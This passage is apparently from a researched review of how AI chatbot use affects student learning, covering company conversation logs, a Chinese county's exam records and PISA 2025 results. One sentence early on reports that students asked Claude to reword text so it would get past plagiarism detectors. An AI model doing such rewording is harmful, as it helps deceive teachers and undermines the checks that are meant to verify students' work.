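Platform records can show behaviour that students may not admit to. In surveys cited by Rismanchian and colleagues, the share of middle- and high-school students who report cheating has stayed about the same since before ChatGPT. But in their earlier study of 70 undergraduates, which tracked how the students did their coursework, more than half of those who clearly used AI denied it. A fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, November 2026) also found that undergraduates report much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves.

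ALEKS records show how long a student took and whether the answer was right, but not what the student typed into a chatbot. Only the AI companies hold those conversations in large numbers. In April 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of 574,740 academic conversations that people with university email addresses had with its chatbot, Claude, over 18 days. In 47% of them, the student asked for an answer or text with little back-and-forth, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Some wanted answers to multiple-choice questions, and others wanted text reworded to get past plagiarism detectors.

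This 47% does not measure how much work students outsource, because a short request may come from a student checking an answer they have already worked out, and a long conversation can end with Claude having done all the work. Computer science students were also overrepresented, making up 38.6% of the sample but only 5.4% of American students, and some of the users may have been university staff. Anthropic did not know the students' grades, so it could not tell from the logs what any of them learned.

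OpenAI has much more data but reports less about how students use its chatbot for homework. Its report *Learning Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 460 million messages a week about schoolwork in the United States at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million in the summer. Messages increase on Sunday evenings, as expected if many students are finishing homework. The report also says that 58% of "self-testing" conversations include the learner's own attempt, but OpenAI selected those conversations because the user seemed to be practising, so the figure does not apply to homework chats in general. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis does not establish how often students are practising productively and how often they just want a quick answer.

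Even trends in the logs can mislead. The share of Claude conversations about coursework fell from 19% in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The company attributes part of the fall to winter holidays and notes that new casual users were also joining, so students may not have changed their habits.

Outside researchers can rarely check such figures. In *Enabling independent research* (2026), Anthropic says that data on real AI use are "concentrated in a handful of labs" and describes a pilot in which three outside groups analysed about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read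 the originals. None of the three groups studied students' learning.

To measure learning, researchers would need to link students' conversations with their results on unaided tests. In March 2026, OpenAI announced tools to track how students use ChatGPT and how their persistence, motivation and problem-solving change over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). The company planned to run large studies before releasing the tools widely. It is also working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study ChatGPT in Estonian schools, where more than 20,000 students have access to it. By August 2026, the Estonian project had no results on learning.

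## A Chinese county's exam records, 2022 to 2025

The ALEKS records show how homework times and test scores changed, but not which students used AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combines three school years of marks for most secondary students in one Chinese county with a survey that asked when they had first used generative AI. Students' scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by about 20% within six months of starting to use it.

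The study covers far more students than any of the experiments, follows them for much longer, and let them choose their own tools. However, its results depend on students' memories of when they started using AI. The most quoted figures, losses of 18% and 24% on entrance exams, apply only to students who started early.

### What the county recorded

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. Its output per person is slightly under $6,000 a year. The survey reached 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at five junior and four senior high schools. These students make up 90% of the county's secondary enrolment, and most of the rest live in remote rural areas.

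The local education bureau supplied the marks. Teachers set and marked closed-book exams every month, in seven subjects at junior high school and nine at senior high school. The researchers also had results from exams that the county set for all schools, and from two provincial entrance exams. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, determines which high school a student enters. The Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, is the only basis for college admission. The bureau had marks only from each student's current school, so the records cover three years for students in grades 9 and 12, two for grades 8 and 11, and one for grades 7 and 10.

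Students downloaded their weekly homework from a digital platform and submitted their answers there. Strömberg and colleagues treat the time between download and submission as the time spent on the assignment. This measure is rough because it includes breaks, such as a stop for dinner. But more detailed records for some students show that 99% finished one assignment before opening the next, so the intervals rarely overlap.

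In late June 2025, teachers sent the survey to their classes over the messaging service WeChat and told students to check the registration dates in their AI apps before answering. More than 96% of the students gave valid answers, and about 80% said they had used generative AI. According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*, 47% of the users named Doubao and 36% named DeepSeek, both general-purpose chatbots. Hardly any students used AI in 2022, and use stayed low throughout 2023. It rose quickly from September 2024 and again from January 2025, when DeepSeek released new models.

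### Comparing users with students who never started

To limit selection bias, the researchers used difference-in-differences. They grouped students by the month in which they started using AI, and set each group against the students who had still not started by June 2025. For the group that started in month g, the effect in a later month t is:

effect(g, t) = [average score in month t − average score in month g−1, for students who started in month g] − [average score in month t − average score in month g−1, for students who never started]

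Scores are percentages of the average among students who had not yet started using AI, so 100 is that group's average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students who started in October 2024 averaged 100 that September and 82 the following April, while students who never started went from 100 to 101. The first group changed by −18 and the second by +1, so the estimated effect is −19.

This calculation measures the effect of AI only if both groups' scores would have changed equally without it. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. If Y⁰ is the score a student would get without AI, it can be written as:

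average of [Y⁰(t) − Y⁰(g−1)] for students who started in month g = average of [Y⁰(t) − Y⁰(g−1)] for students who never started

Nobody can observe how the scores of students who started using AI would have changed if they had not started. Researchers can only check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. Over the ten months before students started, their exam scores followed almost the same path as those of students who never did, differing by only about 0.2%. Parents' jobs, family income and initial exam scores were also similar. The largest gap, in the share of parents in knowledge-intensive work, was 0.1 standard deviations.

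Because students started using AI in different months, the estimated effect depends on the statistical method. A standard regression, which gives every student and every month its own average level, also uses earlier starters as a comparison for later ones. That works if the effect is immediate and constant, but here it grew for about six months. Suppose that in spring a new group drops by 8 points, while a group that started in the autumn is still losing marks and drops by 5. Comparing the two would put the new group's loss at only 3 points.

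Strömberg and colleagues therefore used a method by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which compares each starting group only with students who never started and then averages the results. It gives an average loss of 13.5% over all the months after starting, compared with 10.4% from the standard regression. For months six to ten, when the effect had stopped growing, every method the researchers tried gives a loss of about 20%.

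### Homework marks went up and exam marks went down

| Outcome | Effect 6 to 10 months after starting | In standard deviations | Average effect over all months since starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | +1.9 | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes (from 64 to 45) | – | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −1.4 | −13% |

The margin of error for the 20% loss is less than one percentage point either way, so chance is not a serious explanation.

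In Turkey, the students with GPT Base did worse on an exam at the end of the same lesson, while in the Chinese county the loss was small in the first month and grew over about half a year. The researchers suggest that the Turkish students lost marks immediately because GPT Base already had the homework questions in its instructions, whereas the Chinese students had to learn how to get homework answers from a general-purpose chatbot. Homework times also fell gradually, which supports this explanation. Gaps in knowledge may have accumulated too, since the exam losses kept growing relative to the time saved.

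### Percentages and standard deviations

A loss of 1.4 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. This is a very large effect for education research, but it partly results from how the researchers averaged the marks.

The monthly exam score is an average across the subjects each student took. A student who is strong in mathematics and weak in history has an unremarkable average, so averages vary less between students than marks in single subjects do. The SD of the monthly average was 14.7% of the baseline score. In single subjects it ranged from 20.6% in Chinese to 42.9% in chemistry, and was about 29% on average. Dividing the 20% loss by each gives:

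20 ÷ 14.7 ≈ 1.4 SD
20 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.7 SD

Most education research measures effects on a single test, so 0.7 SD is the better figure to compare with other studies. It corresponds to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

Measured in standard deviations, the Chinese students' loss in mathematics was more than four times the loss in Turkey (0.84 SD against 0.19 SD). Strömberg and colleagues describe their effect as similar in size to the Turkish one, but only the percentages are close, at 22% for mathematics in China and 17% in Turkey. The Turkish loss looks large as a percentage only because marks on that exam were so low.

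### Losses on the entrance exams

About 8,300 students in grades 9 and 12 took an entrance exam in June 2025, and 78% of them had used AI. On average, the users scored about 7% lower on both the Zhongkao and the Gaokao. A simpler regression that controls for earlier exam scores gives a loss of 5% to 6%. In the monthly exams that June, the losses were larger, at 14% in grade 9 and 11% in grade 12.

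One would expect a smaller loss on entrance exams at this stage, because they cover several years of work, while monthly exams cover recent lessons. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the Gaokao material without it.

Losses were much larger for students who had started using AI two or more years before the exams, at 24% on the Zhongkao (1.5 SD) and 18% on the Gaokao (1.3 SD). The simpler regression gives 23% and 14%, so the Gaokao estimate is less certain. These students had started by June 2023, two months before Doubao's launch. ChatGPT was banned in mainland China, though some students used software to get around the block.

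The paper doesn't report the size of this early group, but the average losses put an upper limit on it. If nobody gained from AI, a group that lost 24% can be at most 29% of users when the average loss is 7%, because 0.29 × 24 ≈ 7. The same calculation for the Gaokao gives 39%. These limits are about 900 students in grade 9 and 1,300 in grade 12. The real numbers are probably much lower, since the limits assume that everyone who started later lost nothing.

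Most press accounts gave the early group's losses as the general result. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026, Fortune) reported that entrance-exam scores fell by 18% to 24%. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026, South China Morning Post) gave the 24% and 18% drops as the result for AI users after two years, without noting how few had used it that long. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* also left out the 7% average. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) went further and said that "overall student performance" had fallen by 24% and 18% by June 2025. The estimated fall is about 5.5% when averaged over all students who took the exams, including those who did not use AI.

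The journalists had some excuse, because the paper's abstract gives the 18% and 24% figures but omits the 7%. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, was one of the few outlets to report the 7% as well.

It is also risky to assume that students who started using AI in 2025 will lose 18% to 24% by 2027. Students with the highest initial marks started two to three months earlier than those with the lowest, and high achievers lost more from AI. The early group's large losses may therefore partly reflect its larger share of high achievers, as well as its longer use of AI.

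### How homework times suggest outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues inferred outsourcing from the county's records of homework time, homework marks and exam marks, without seeing what students typed into their chatbots.

Students who did not use AI generally took at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who took longer had better homework and exam marks. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users. These students did very badly in exams, but their homework marks were very high, about what one would expect from the chatbots themselves. In one set of tests that the researchers cite, two leading Chinese models answered roughly 90% of school questions correctly.

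The researchers count a user as outsourcing if they finish in under 50 minutes, and as fully outsourcing if they finish in under 45. They found that 58% of users were outsourcing, 34% fully. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the shares were 81% and 50%.

AI is the most likely explanation for quick, accurate homework combined with poor exam marks. Copying from a friend would produce the same pattern, but students could do that before chatbots existed, and very few non-users finished that quickly. The 50-minute limit is only a statistical dividing line. Some students who finished just under it may have done much of the work themselves, while others who took slightly longer may have had AI write one of their answers.

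A teacher who relies on homework marks will now often misjudge students. Better homework went with better exam results among students who didn't use AI, but with worse exam results among AI users whose homework marks were above average. AI users with average homework marks spent 62 minutes on homework, and those with marks 20% above average spent 43.

### Users who kept working as long as before

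Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. They scored about the same on exams as non-users who took as long, and higher on homework, which suggests that they were using AI. Their exam marks had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the best students.

Strömberg and colleagues use simple algebra to show that these users' average does not hide a loss among those who did their homework with AI. Suppose a share s of the users in this range do their homework with AI, and the others do it without and score like non-users. The group's average exam score is then s × (score with AI) + (1 − s) × (score of non-users). If this average equals the non-users' score, the score with AI must equal it too, for any s above zero. They conclude that AI reduced the time most students spent learning, but not how much they learned in an hour of homework.

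*The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley's August 2026 essay on the study, quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued on social media that students using AI do as well or better once study time is taken into account. Riley objects that this adjustment removes the main finding, because AI does its harm by reducing study time. Riley is right if the question is what happens when teenagers get chatbots. Richards's comparison instead tests whether an hour of homework with AI teaches less than an hour without it. On that question, the Chinese data show no harm, and no benefit except at the longest homework times.

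That exception is based on very few students. Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users averaged 75 minutes or more on their homework, each in a single month. Users with normal homework times were also disproportionately recent starters, so some of them may have lost marks later. And because students choose how long to work, those who still spent an hour on homework while using AI may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with it. Strömberg and colleagues therefore do not claim that making everyone spend an hour on homework would restore their marks.

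The time saved also seems too small to explain the loss. Students in the county study for 42 to 44 hours a week, and AI users cut their homework by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5% to 6% of their study time, but their exam scores fell by 20%. The paper offers two explanations: students who outsource their weekly homework probably outsource other schoolwork too, and practising problems teaches more per hour than most kinds of study, as Roediger and Karpicke's experiment would suggest. Students who skip the practice may also follow the next lesson less well. These explanations are reasonable, but the data cannot show whether together they account for a loss this large.

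### Which subjects and students lost most

The losses differ by subject, and the order depends partly on the unit.

| Subject | Loss in monthly exams | Average SD of a single subject | Loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences (politics, history, geography) | 27% | 29.7% | 0.9 |
| Science and mathematics | 22% | 32.1% | 0.7 |
| English | 17% | 24.6% | 0.7 |
| Chinese | 9% | 20.6% | 0.4 |

Scores in science and mathematics fell by a larger percentage than scores in English, but by about the same amount in standard deviations. On both measures, scores fell most in social sciences and least in Chinese. Most experiments on AI have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where the harm is greatest.

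The losses in social sciences, however, do not fit well with what students reported. In the June 2025 survey, 66% said they used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% did for each of the other subjects. Since 80% of students used AI, at most about half of those users had its help with politics or geography. If only those students lost marks, their marks would have had to fall by more than half for the average loss among all users to reach 27%. More likely, students understated how widely they used AI, or having AI do their homework in one subject weakened their work in others. A cause other than AI homework help could also have lowered marks in every subject.

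Junior high students lost 24% and senior high students 17%. Teachers told the researchers that senior students had more supervised work and faced stricter limits on AI. Boys lost slightly more than girls, 21.6% against 18.4%, mainly because they used AI for more hours. The top third of students by September 2022 marks lost 24%, and the bottom third lost 16%. Chatbots therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak students in this county, but only because strong students lost more.

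Students who reported up to one hour of AI use a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the losses, but it is not proof, because students choose how much to use AI, and a student who has given up on a subject may use it more.

### The loss became smaller over time

The estimated loss five months after students started using AI was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. A change in the kind of student who starts using AI could produce this decline. To test for that, Strömberg and colleagues followed one fixed group, the students who said they had started in October 2022, and found roughly the same decline in the loss. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting.

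If so, part of the harm may be temporary. The improvement is hard to attribute to better chatbots, because a chatbot that answers more questions correctly also makes it easier for students to outsource their work. Riley doubts that the improvement will last, since companies now market to students AI agents that can complete whole assignments.

Schools had trouble seeing the harm as it happened. The researchers multiplied the loss per user by the share of users and estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. The figure rose to 9.9% by June 2025. Teachers also usually see a student's marks in only one subject, where a 20% drop over six months occurs in about 4% of cases even without AI.

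### Could something other than AI explain the fall?

The most obvious weakness is that students had to report in June 2025 when they had started using AI, in some cases more than two years earlier. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if the reported dates were too late, marks would have started falling before those dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would only make the loss appear to build up more slowly.

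This reply does not cover students whose marks influenced their memory of the date. A student who links AI with the term in which their results collapsed may report that they started using it that term. The data would then show steady marks before the reported date and a fall after it, even if AI had little to do with the fall. Checking registration dates would prevent this, but the researchers do not know how many students checked.

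The earliest dates are particularly doubtful. The five-month estimates begin in February 2023, with students who said they had started using AI in September 2022, and the fixed group started in October 2022. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and Doubao came out in August 2023. The researchers acknowledge that the tools available in September 2022 were more limited, but they cite tests from studies published in 2023 and 2024 as evidence that early chatbots could do schoolwork. It is hard to see what these students could have used in 2022 that would have lowered their marks by a quarter within five months.

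If the students' start dates are wrong, the 24% and 18% losses on the entrance exams and the apparent shrinking of the loss over time become unreliable, because they depend most on early starters. The overall 20% loss is less affected because it also includes students who started as late as December 2024.

The survey answers also separate AI users from non-users surprisingly well. Few students can have hidden their use, even though their own teachers had sent the survey, because almost none of those who denied using AI finished their homework as quickly as users typically did. By contrast, many of the American undergraduates whom Rismanchian and colleagues tracked did hide their use.

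Students' results might have fallen because of something else that happened when they turned to AI. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, raises this possibility in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents move away for work, and their children's results drop sharply. A child left at home might also start relying on a chatbot, and the drop caused by the parents' absence would then be blamed on AI.

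Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks should also have hit students not using AI, the large majority in 2022 and 2023. Yet only five students in the sample lost more than 20% in six months without using AI. Demombynes accepts that shocks cannot explain most of the loss, and thinks their role was probably very minor. The reply is convincing on this point, but it also means that illness, family trouble and teenage loss of interest hardly ever caused a large fall in the average marks of students not using AI, which is surprising in a county of this size.

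Spillover from AI users to non-users could also bias the comparison, as could teachers setting easier exams as marks fell, but there is little sign of either. Non-users did no worse in classes where many students used AI than in other classes. Moving from a class with no AI users to one where everyone else used AI would have lowered a non-user's score by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way. These records therefore don't show a fall among non-users like the apparent one at Maryland. The loss was about 23% on the county-wide exams, which are the same for every school, so easier papers at individual schools cannot have produced the result.

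The evidence on entrance exams is weaker. Students take each of these exams only once, so the researchers could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed similar trends beforehand. As a baseline, they used the monthly exam score from just before a student started using AI, which means comparing two different kinds of exam. For grade 12, they could also check the 2022 Zhongkao results, and future users and non-users had scored almost exactly the same before generative AI was widely available, which is reassuring. The researchers add that the entrance and monthly exams show nearly the same pattern across subjects. This is weaker support, because anything else that lowered a student's monthly marks would probably lower their entrance marks in the same subjects.

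### The size of the effect

Demombynes calls a loss of 1.4 SD extraordinarily large and notes that the gain from AI tutoring in Nigeria, 0.31 SD, is less than a quarter of it. The single-subject loss of about 0.7 SD is the better comparison, and the Nigerian gain is a little under half of that. Even 0.7 SD is far larger than most other estimates of AI's harm. The ALEKS placement tests suggest a loss of about 0.16 SD, though that average includes students who did not use AI. Barcaui's surprise test in Brazil, at 0.68 SD, is the closest match, but only 85 students took it.

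Some of the difference may be real, because the Chinese students used AI for months in every subject, whereas the Turkish students used it for four lessons in one subject.

The spread of the marks is another reason for caution. Averaging each student's marks across subjects halved the SD in this county, but it should reduce the SD only a little if students who do well in one subject also do well in others. With about seven subjects per student, the halving implies a correlation between subjects of only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean that the marks rise and fall together perfectly. Marks in different school subjects are usually much more closely correlated. Careless marking by teachers cannot explain the low correlation, because the SD also halves on the entrance exams, where two people mark each answer independently. The 20% loss could still be right, but this makes 1.4 SD a poor guide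 to what other schools should expect.

Other researchers have so far been fairly positive about the study. Riley asked three education researchers to check its methods, and all three approved. Demombynes calls it careful and rigorous, and expects Strömberg and colleagues to address outside shocks during peer review. They published it in 2026 as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. Repeating the study in another county, with start dates taken from the apps' own records, would directly test its weakest point.

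## PISA 2025: AI use and test scores in 91 countries and economies

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests each student only once, but it covers far more of the world than the Chinese records, which follow students in a single county for up to three years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The results, released on 8 September 2026, were the first since chatbots became common. Students who regularly had AI draft their written work scored lower in science than those who did not, and average scores in reading and mathematics fell to their lowest levels so far. Neither finding shows that AI lowers scores, because AI users differ from non-users in other ways and much of the fall came before ChatGPT.

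### How PISA works

The OECD first ran PISA in 2000 and repeated it about every three years until 2025. A sample of 15-year-olds takes two hours of computer-based tests, and each round concentrates on one subject. In 2025 that was science, so the OECD's analysis of AI uses science scores. Schleicher (2026) points out in *Insights and Interpretations* that students do not revise for PISA and that the results do not affect their grades. They therefore have little reason to cheat, which makes PISA useful as an unaided test, but they also have little reason to try hard.

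According to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026), PISA emphasises solving problems and applying knowledge. A student who has forgotten last month's lessons would lose marks in monthly exams like those in the Chinese county but might lose few in PISA.

In science, the gap between students at the 90th and 10th percentiles averages 258 points across OECD countries. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap is about 2.56 standard deviations (SD), so 1 SD is about 100 points and 20 points is about 0.2 SD. The OECD also treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, and news reports usually use this conversion. But in *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the OECD estimates that a year's gain ranges from about 10 points in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom, and warns against using one figure everywhere.

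### Science scores by type of AI use

In 2025, the OECD asked students for the first time how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. Students answered separately for four purposes, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". Hong (2026), in *AI is hurting student test scores*, reports that 86% of students in OECD countries had used a chatbot for at least one of these purposes, including those who did so only once or twice a year. About one in five used AI almost daily, according to the OECD.

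The table combines the OECD's findings on science scores with average shares of weekly users from the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

| Purpose | Students using AI for this at least weekly | Science scores |
|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 45.5% | Weekly users level with non-users; near-daily and occasional users lower |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31.2% | Non-users highest, then monthly to weekly users; rare and near-daily users lower |
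| Summarising a set text | 29.7% | Same pattern as for research |
| Drafting texts for writing assignments | 28.8% | Non-users 509, near-daily users 481; smaller advantage for moderate users |

The 28-point gap for drafting is about 0.28 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. It is larger than the 0.19 SD that students lost after practising with GPT Base in Turkey. Averaged over the three specific tasks, non-users scored about 20 points higher than users.

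The Star reported that students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did better than everyone else, including non-users. The OECD describes these weekly users and non-users as performing at a similar level, so any difference between them must be small. "To help me learn" is also vague, since it could cover both a student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and one who asks for worksheet answers and considers that learning.

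About six in ten students said that teachers had asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information in class. Among daily AI users, those who regularly did such tasks scored 13 points higher in science, according to The Star. But the OECD found no link, on average, between these tasks and science scores after adjusting for the family background of the students and their schools. Students who had practised judging online information in general still scored higher after the adjustment. Lessons in judging AI output may still help, but the 13-point gap is weak evidence that they do.

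### Adjusting for family background

The scores of 509 and 481 are the OECD's regression estimates of what non-users and near-daily users would score if they came from similarly well-off families. Adjusting for family background can make a large difference. Students scored 13 points lower in science in schools whose principals said that a lack of digital resources hindered teaching, but only 2 points lower after the OECD adjusted for socio-economic status.

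For AI, the adjustment probably has the opposite effect and widens the gap between non-users and near-daily users, which is 28 points after adjustment. Students who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, and richer students usually score higher. Poverty therefore cannot explain the frequent users' lower scores.

However, family background accounts for only 12% of the variation in science scores within a country. Adjusting for it does not remove most of the differences between students, including the most important one here, how good they were at science before they started using AI.

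### Why the gaps do not show cause

Schleicher suggests that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. If so, low scores lead to AI use rather than the reverse. In the Chinese county, the strongest students started first, but PISA has no earlier scores to show whether this was true elsewhere. Near-daily users reported more curiosity than students who used AI less often, so they were not simply uninterested in school.

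The results for rare users suggest that selection matters a great deal. Students who rarely used AI for research or summaries scored lower than both non-users and weekly users. Using a chatbot once or twice a year can hardly change what a student knows, so if AI caused the gaps, rare users should score almost as high as non-users and higher than weekly users. Something other than AI must separate rare users from non-users, and it may also explain part of the gap between non-users and daily users.

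The OECD also relied on students to report how often they used AI. The Scottish Government warns that such answers do not show whether pupils used AI appropriately or whether it improved their learning. Some answers in the same questionnaire are hard to believe. About 2% of students said they spent more than seven hours a day on digital devices for leisure while at school, which would fill or exceed most school days. Students who tick the most extreme answer without reading the question probably also do badly on the test. If they also ticked "every day" for AI, they would lower the average score of daily users even if AI had not harmed them.

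The OECD cautions that "these relationships do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" and that they may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it. Hong quotes this warning but also writes that the OECD found AI had led to lower scores and weaker skills, which the OECD did not claim.

### Comparing countries

The score gap between users and non-users varies by country. Students who had AI draft texts weekly or daily scored 29 points lower than other students in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. If AI drafting harmed learning to a similar degree everywhere, the gap should not reverse between countries. Thai students who use AI often may be the ones with good internet access and ambitious parents, while in New Zealand they may be the ones who have fallen behind. What counts as drafting might also differ between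 schools.

Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower average science scores, but AI use accounts for only 16% of the variation in scores between countries. Korea and Singapore, which have large national programmes for digital learning, score near the top, but so do Japan and Estonia, where students use AI much less.

Changes in scores since 2022 give the opposite impression. In nine countries and economies with results for both 2022 and 2025, more than 40% of students had AI draft texts at least weekly: Macao, Thailand, the Philippines, the participating regions of Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Singapore, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates. Science scores rose in six of the nine and fell by no more than two points in the other three, according to Schleicher's figures. None of the nine had as large a fall in reading as the OECD average. In Japan, where almost 40% of students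 never use AI for schoolwork, scores fell by 9 points in science, 13 in reading and 10 in mathematics.

These figures do not show that AI raises scores, since several of the nine started low and may be catching up for other reasons. Education Week notes that countries organise and fund their schools very differently, which makes changes in their scores hard to explain. But anyone who cites the lower scores of countries with heavy AI use as evidence of harm should also consider that many of them are improving.

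### Scores before and after chatbots

Almost no students could have used chatbots for schoolwork before the 2022 round of PISA, because ChatGPT was not released until that November. The table therefore splits the change in average scores across OECD countries at the 2022 round. The middle column is the difference between the other two, so it may be off by a point.

| Subject | Change 2015–2025 | Change 2015–2022 | Change 2022–2025 |
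|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | −14 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −13 | −9 |
| Science | −7 | −4 | −3 (not statistically significant) |

The 28-point fall in reading is the change for all students between 2015 and 2025. It is separate from the 28-point gap in science, which is the difference in 2025 between students who never had AI draft texts and those who did so almost daily.

Reading scores fell by 28 points and mathematics scores by 22, but half of the fall in reading and more than half of the fall in mathematics came before 2022. Reading scores had been falling for longer, from a peak of 501 points in 2012 to 466 in 2025 (Thomas, 2026, *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*). Unless other causes would have raised scores after 2022, AI can explain at most 14 of the points lost in reading and 9 of those lost in mathematics.

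However, reading scores fell faster after 2022. They dropped by 25 points between 2018 and 2025, which implies a loss of 11 points in the four years to 2022 and 14 in the next three, or about 2.8 and then 4.7 points a year. Harm from AI would produce this pattern, but so would any other influence that grew stronger after 2022.

Science scores allow a rough check on the 20-point gap between users and non-users. If AI had lowered the score of every user (86% of students) by 20 points, the average would have fallen by about 17 points since 2022. It fell by 3. Schools' recovery from the pandemic may have hidden some of the harm, but it would have had to offset about 14 of those 17 points. If only the 29% who had AI draft texts at least weekly had lost 20 points, the average would have fallen by about 6 points, and a modest recovery could have hidden half of that. The small drop in science scores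 is therefore good evidence against large harm to all users, but not against harm to heavy users.

### Other explanations for the fall

The students in PISA 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began and many countries closed their schools for months. The length of these closures does not predict how countries' reading scores changed between 2022 and 2025. Colombia and Costa Rica both closed schools for around 20 weeks in early 2020. Reading scores then fell by about 9 points in Colombia and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. Sweden did not close its schools in early 2020, and its scores fell by about 21 points. The pandemic may have done more lasting damage by reducing attendance. On average in OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

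Phones are a popular explanation, and Thomas's article blames a surge in screen time. Students who said digital devices distracted their classmates in most science lessons scored 11 points lower than students who reported no distraction. But students spent slightly less time on digital devices in 2025 than in 2022, both in and out of school. The share who spent more than an hour a day on social networks rose by almost six percentage points, so students may be using screens in ways that do more harm to reading. Nearly half of students now attend schools that ban phones, up from 34% in 2022. Countries that expanded bans the most did not see better changes in science or reading scores than other countries, although bans may take longer to have an effect.

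A decline in sustained reading fits the details of the tests better. Between 2018 and 2022, success rates fell most on questions that required students to evaluate texts and combine information, and least on questions that required them to find one fact. Long texts became a particular problem. The share of quick, wrong answers nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Students' enjoyment of reading fell between 2009 and 2018, well before chatbots, so AI cannot have started the decline. It could make the decline worse, since a student who has a chatbot summarise a set text practises less reading.

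Schleicher also cites PIRLS, an international reading test for children of about nine or ten. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores had appeared earlier in PIRLS, before the children could have used chatbots. This is strong evidence about the students in PISA 2022, many of whom were the right age for PIRLS in 2016, but weaker evidence about those in PISA 2025, who were too young for PIRLS in 2016 and too old for it in 2021.

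Teacher shortages are a poor explanation for the most recent fall. On average, principals reported fewer shortages in 2025 than in 2022, although more than in 2018, and the number of students per teacher also fell. Discipline may matter more, as lower secondary teachers spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018.

Students might also have known as much as before but tried less hard on the test. They did report making less effort than in 2018 and 2022. The OECD tested this explanation by comparing students who took the reading test in the first hour with those who took it in the second. If tiredness or boredom had caused the fall in scores, it should have been larger in the second hour, but in most cases it was larger in the first. Ticking the same answer for every statement in a list is a sign of not reading the questions when some statements contradict others, such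 as those about loneliness and about making friends easily. Students were slightly less likely to do this than before. Neither check would detect students who tried a little less throughout.

Two recent changes fit AI better than they fit most of the older explanations. Homework time fell by 11% between 2022 and 2025, to about 1.4 hours a day. Students handing work over to chatbots would produce such a fall, as the ALEKS and Chinese records suggest, though schools may also have set less homework. Over the same period, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off families and by 4 points among disadvantaged students. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 88 points in 2018 to 77 in 2025, which implies that it widened by about 5 points between 2018 and 2022 and began to narrow only afterwards. Better-off students also use AI more, but PISA does not show whether those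 who used it lost more than those who did not, and that comparison is needed to link their AI use to their falling scores.

The OECD concludes that no single cause explains the decline and that many small changes in students, schools and society probably reinforced one another. This is a reasonable reading of correlations between countries, but it makes AI's contribution hard to isolate, because AI arrived after 2022, when several other influences were already at work.

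### National tests and the next rounds

National tests provide a second measure of whether and when scores fell. In the United States, the federal government's National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the country in subjects including reading and mathematics. An independent measure is especially useful there because too many American schools failed to respond fully in PISA 2025. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that the OECD could not rule out bias in the American results or say in which direction it would go. But even an accurate national average, like a PISA average, combines students who use AI heavily with students who never do.

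*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) describes an attempt to get around this problem without surveying students. ChatGPT use fell in the summers of 2023 and 2024, when schools were closed. The study treats the areas with the largest summer falls as the ones where students relied on it most for schoolwork, and compares their high-school test results with those of other areas. It measures use by web traffic in 15 states and by Google searches for "chatgpt" in each state and metropolitan area. It found no meaningful positive or negative effect on scores in any subject, or among weak or strong students.

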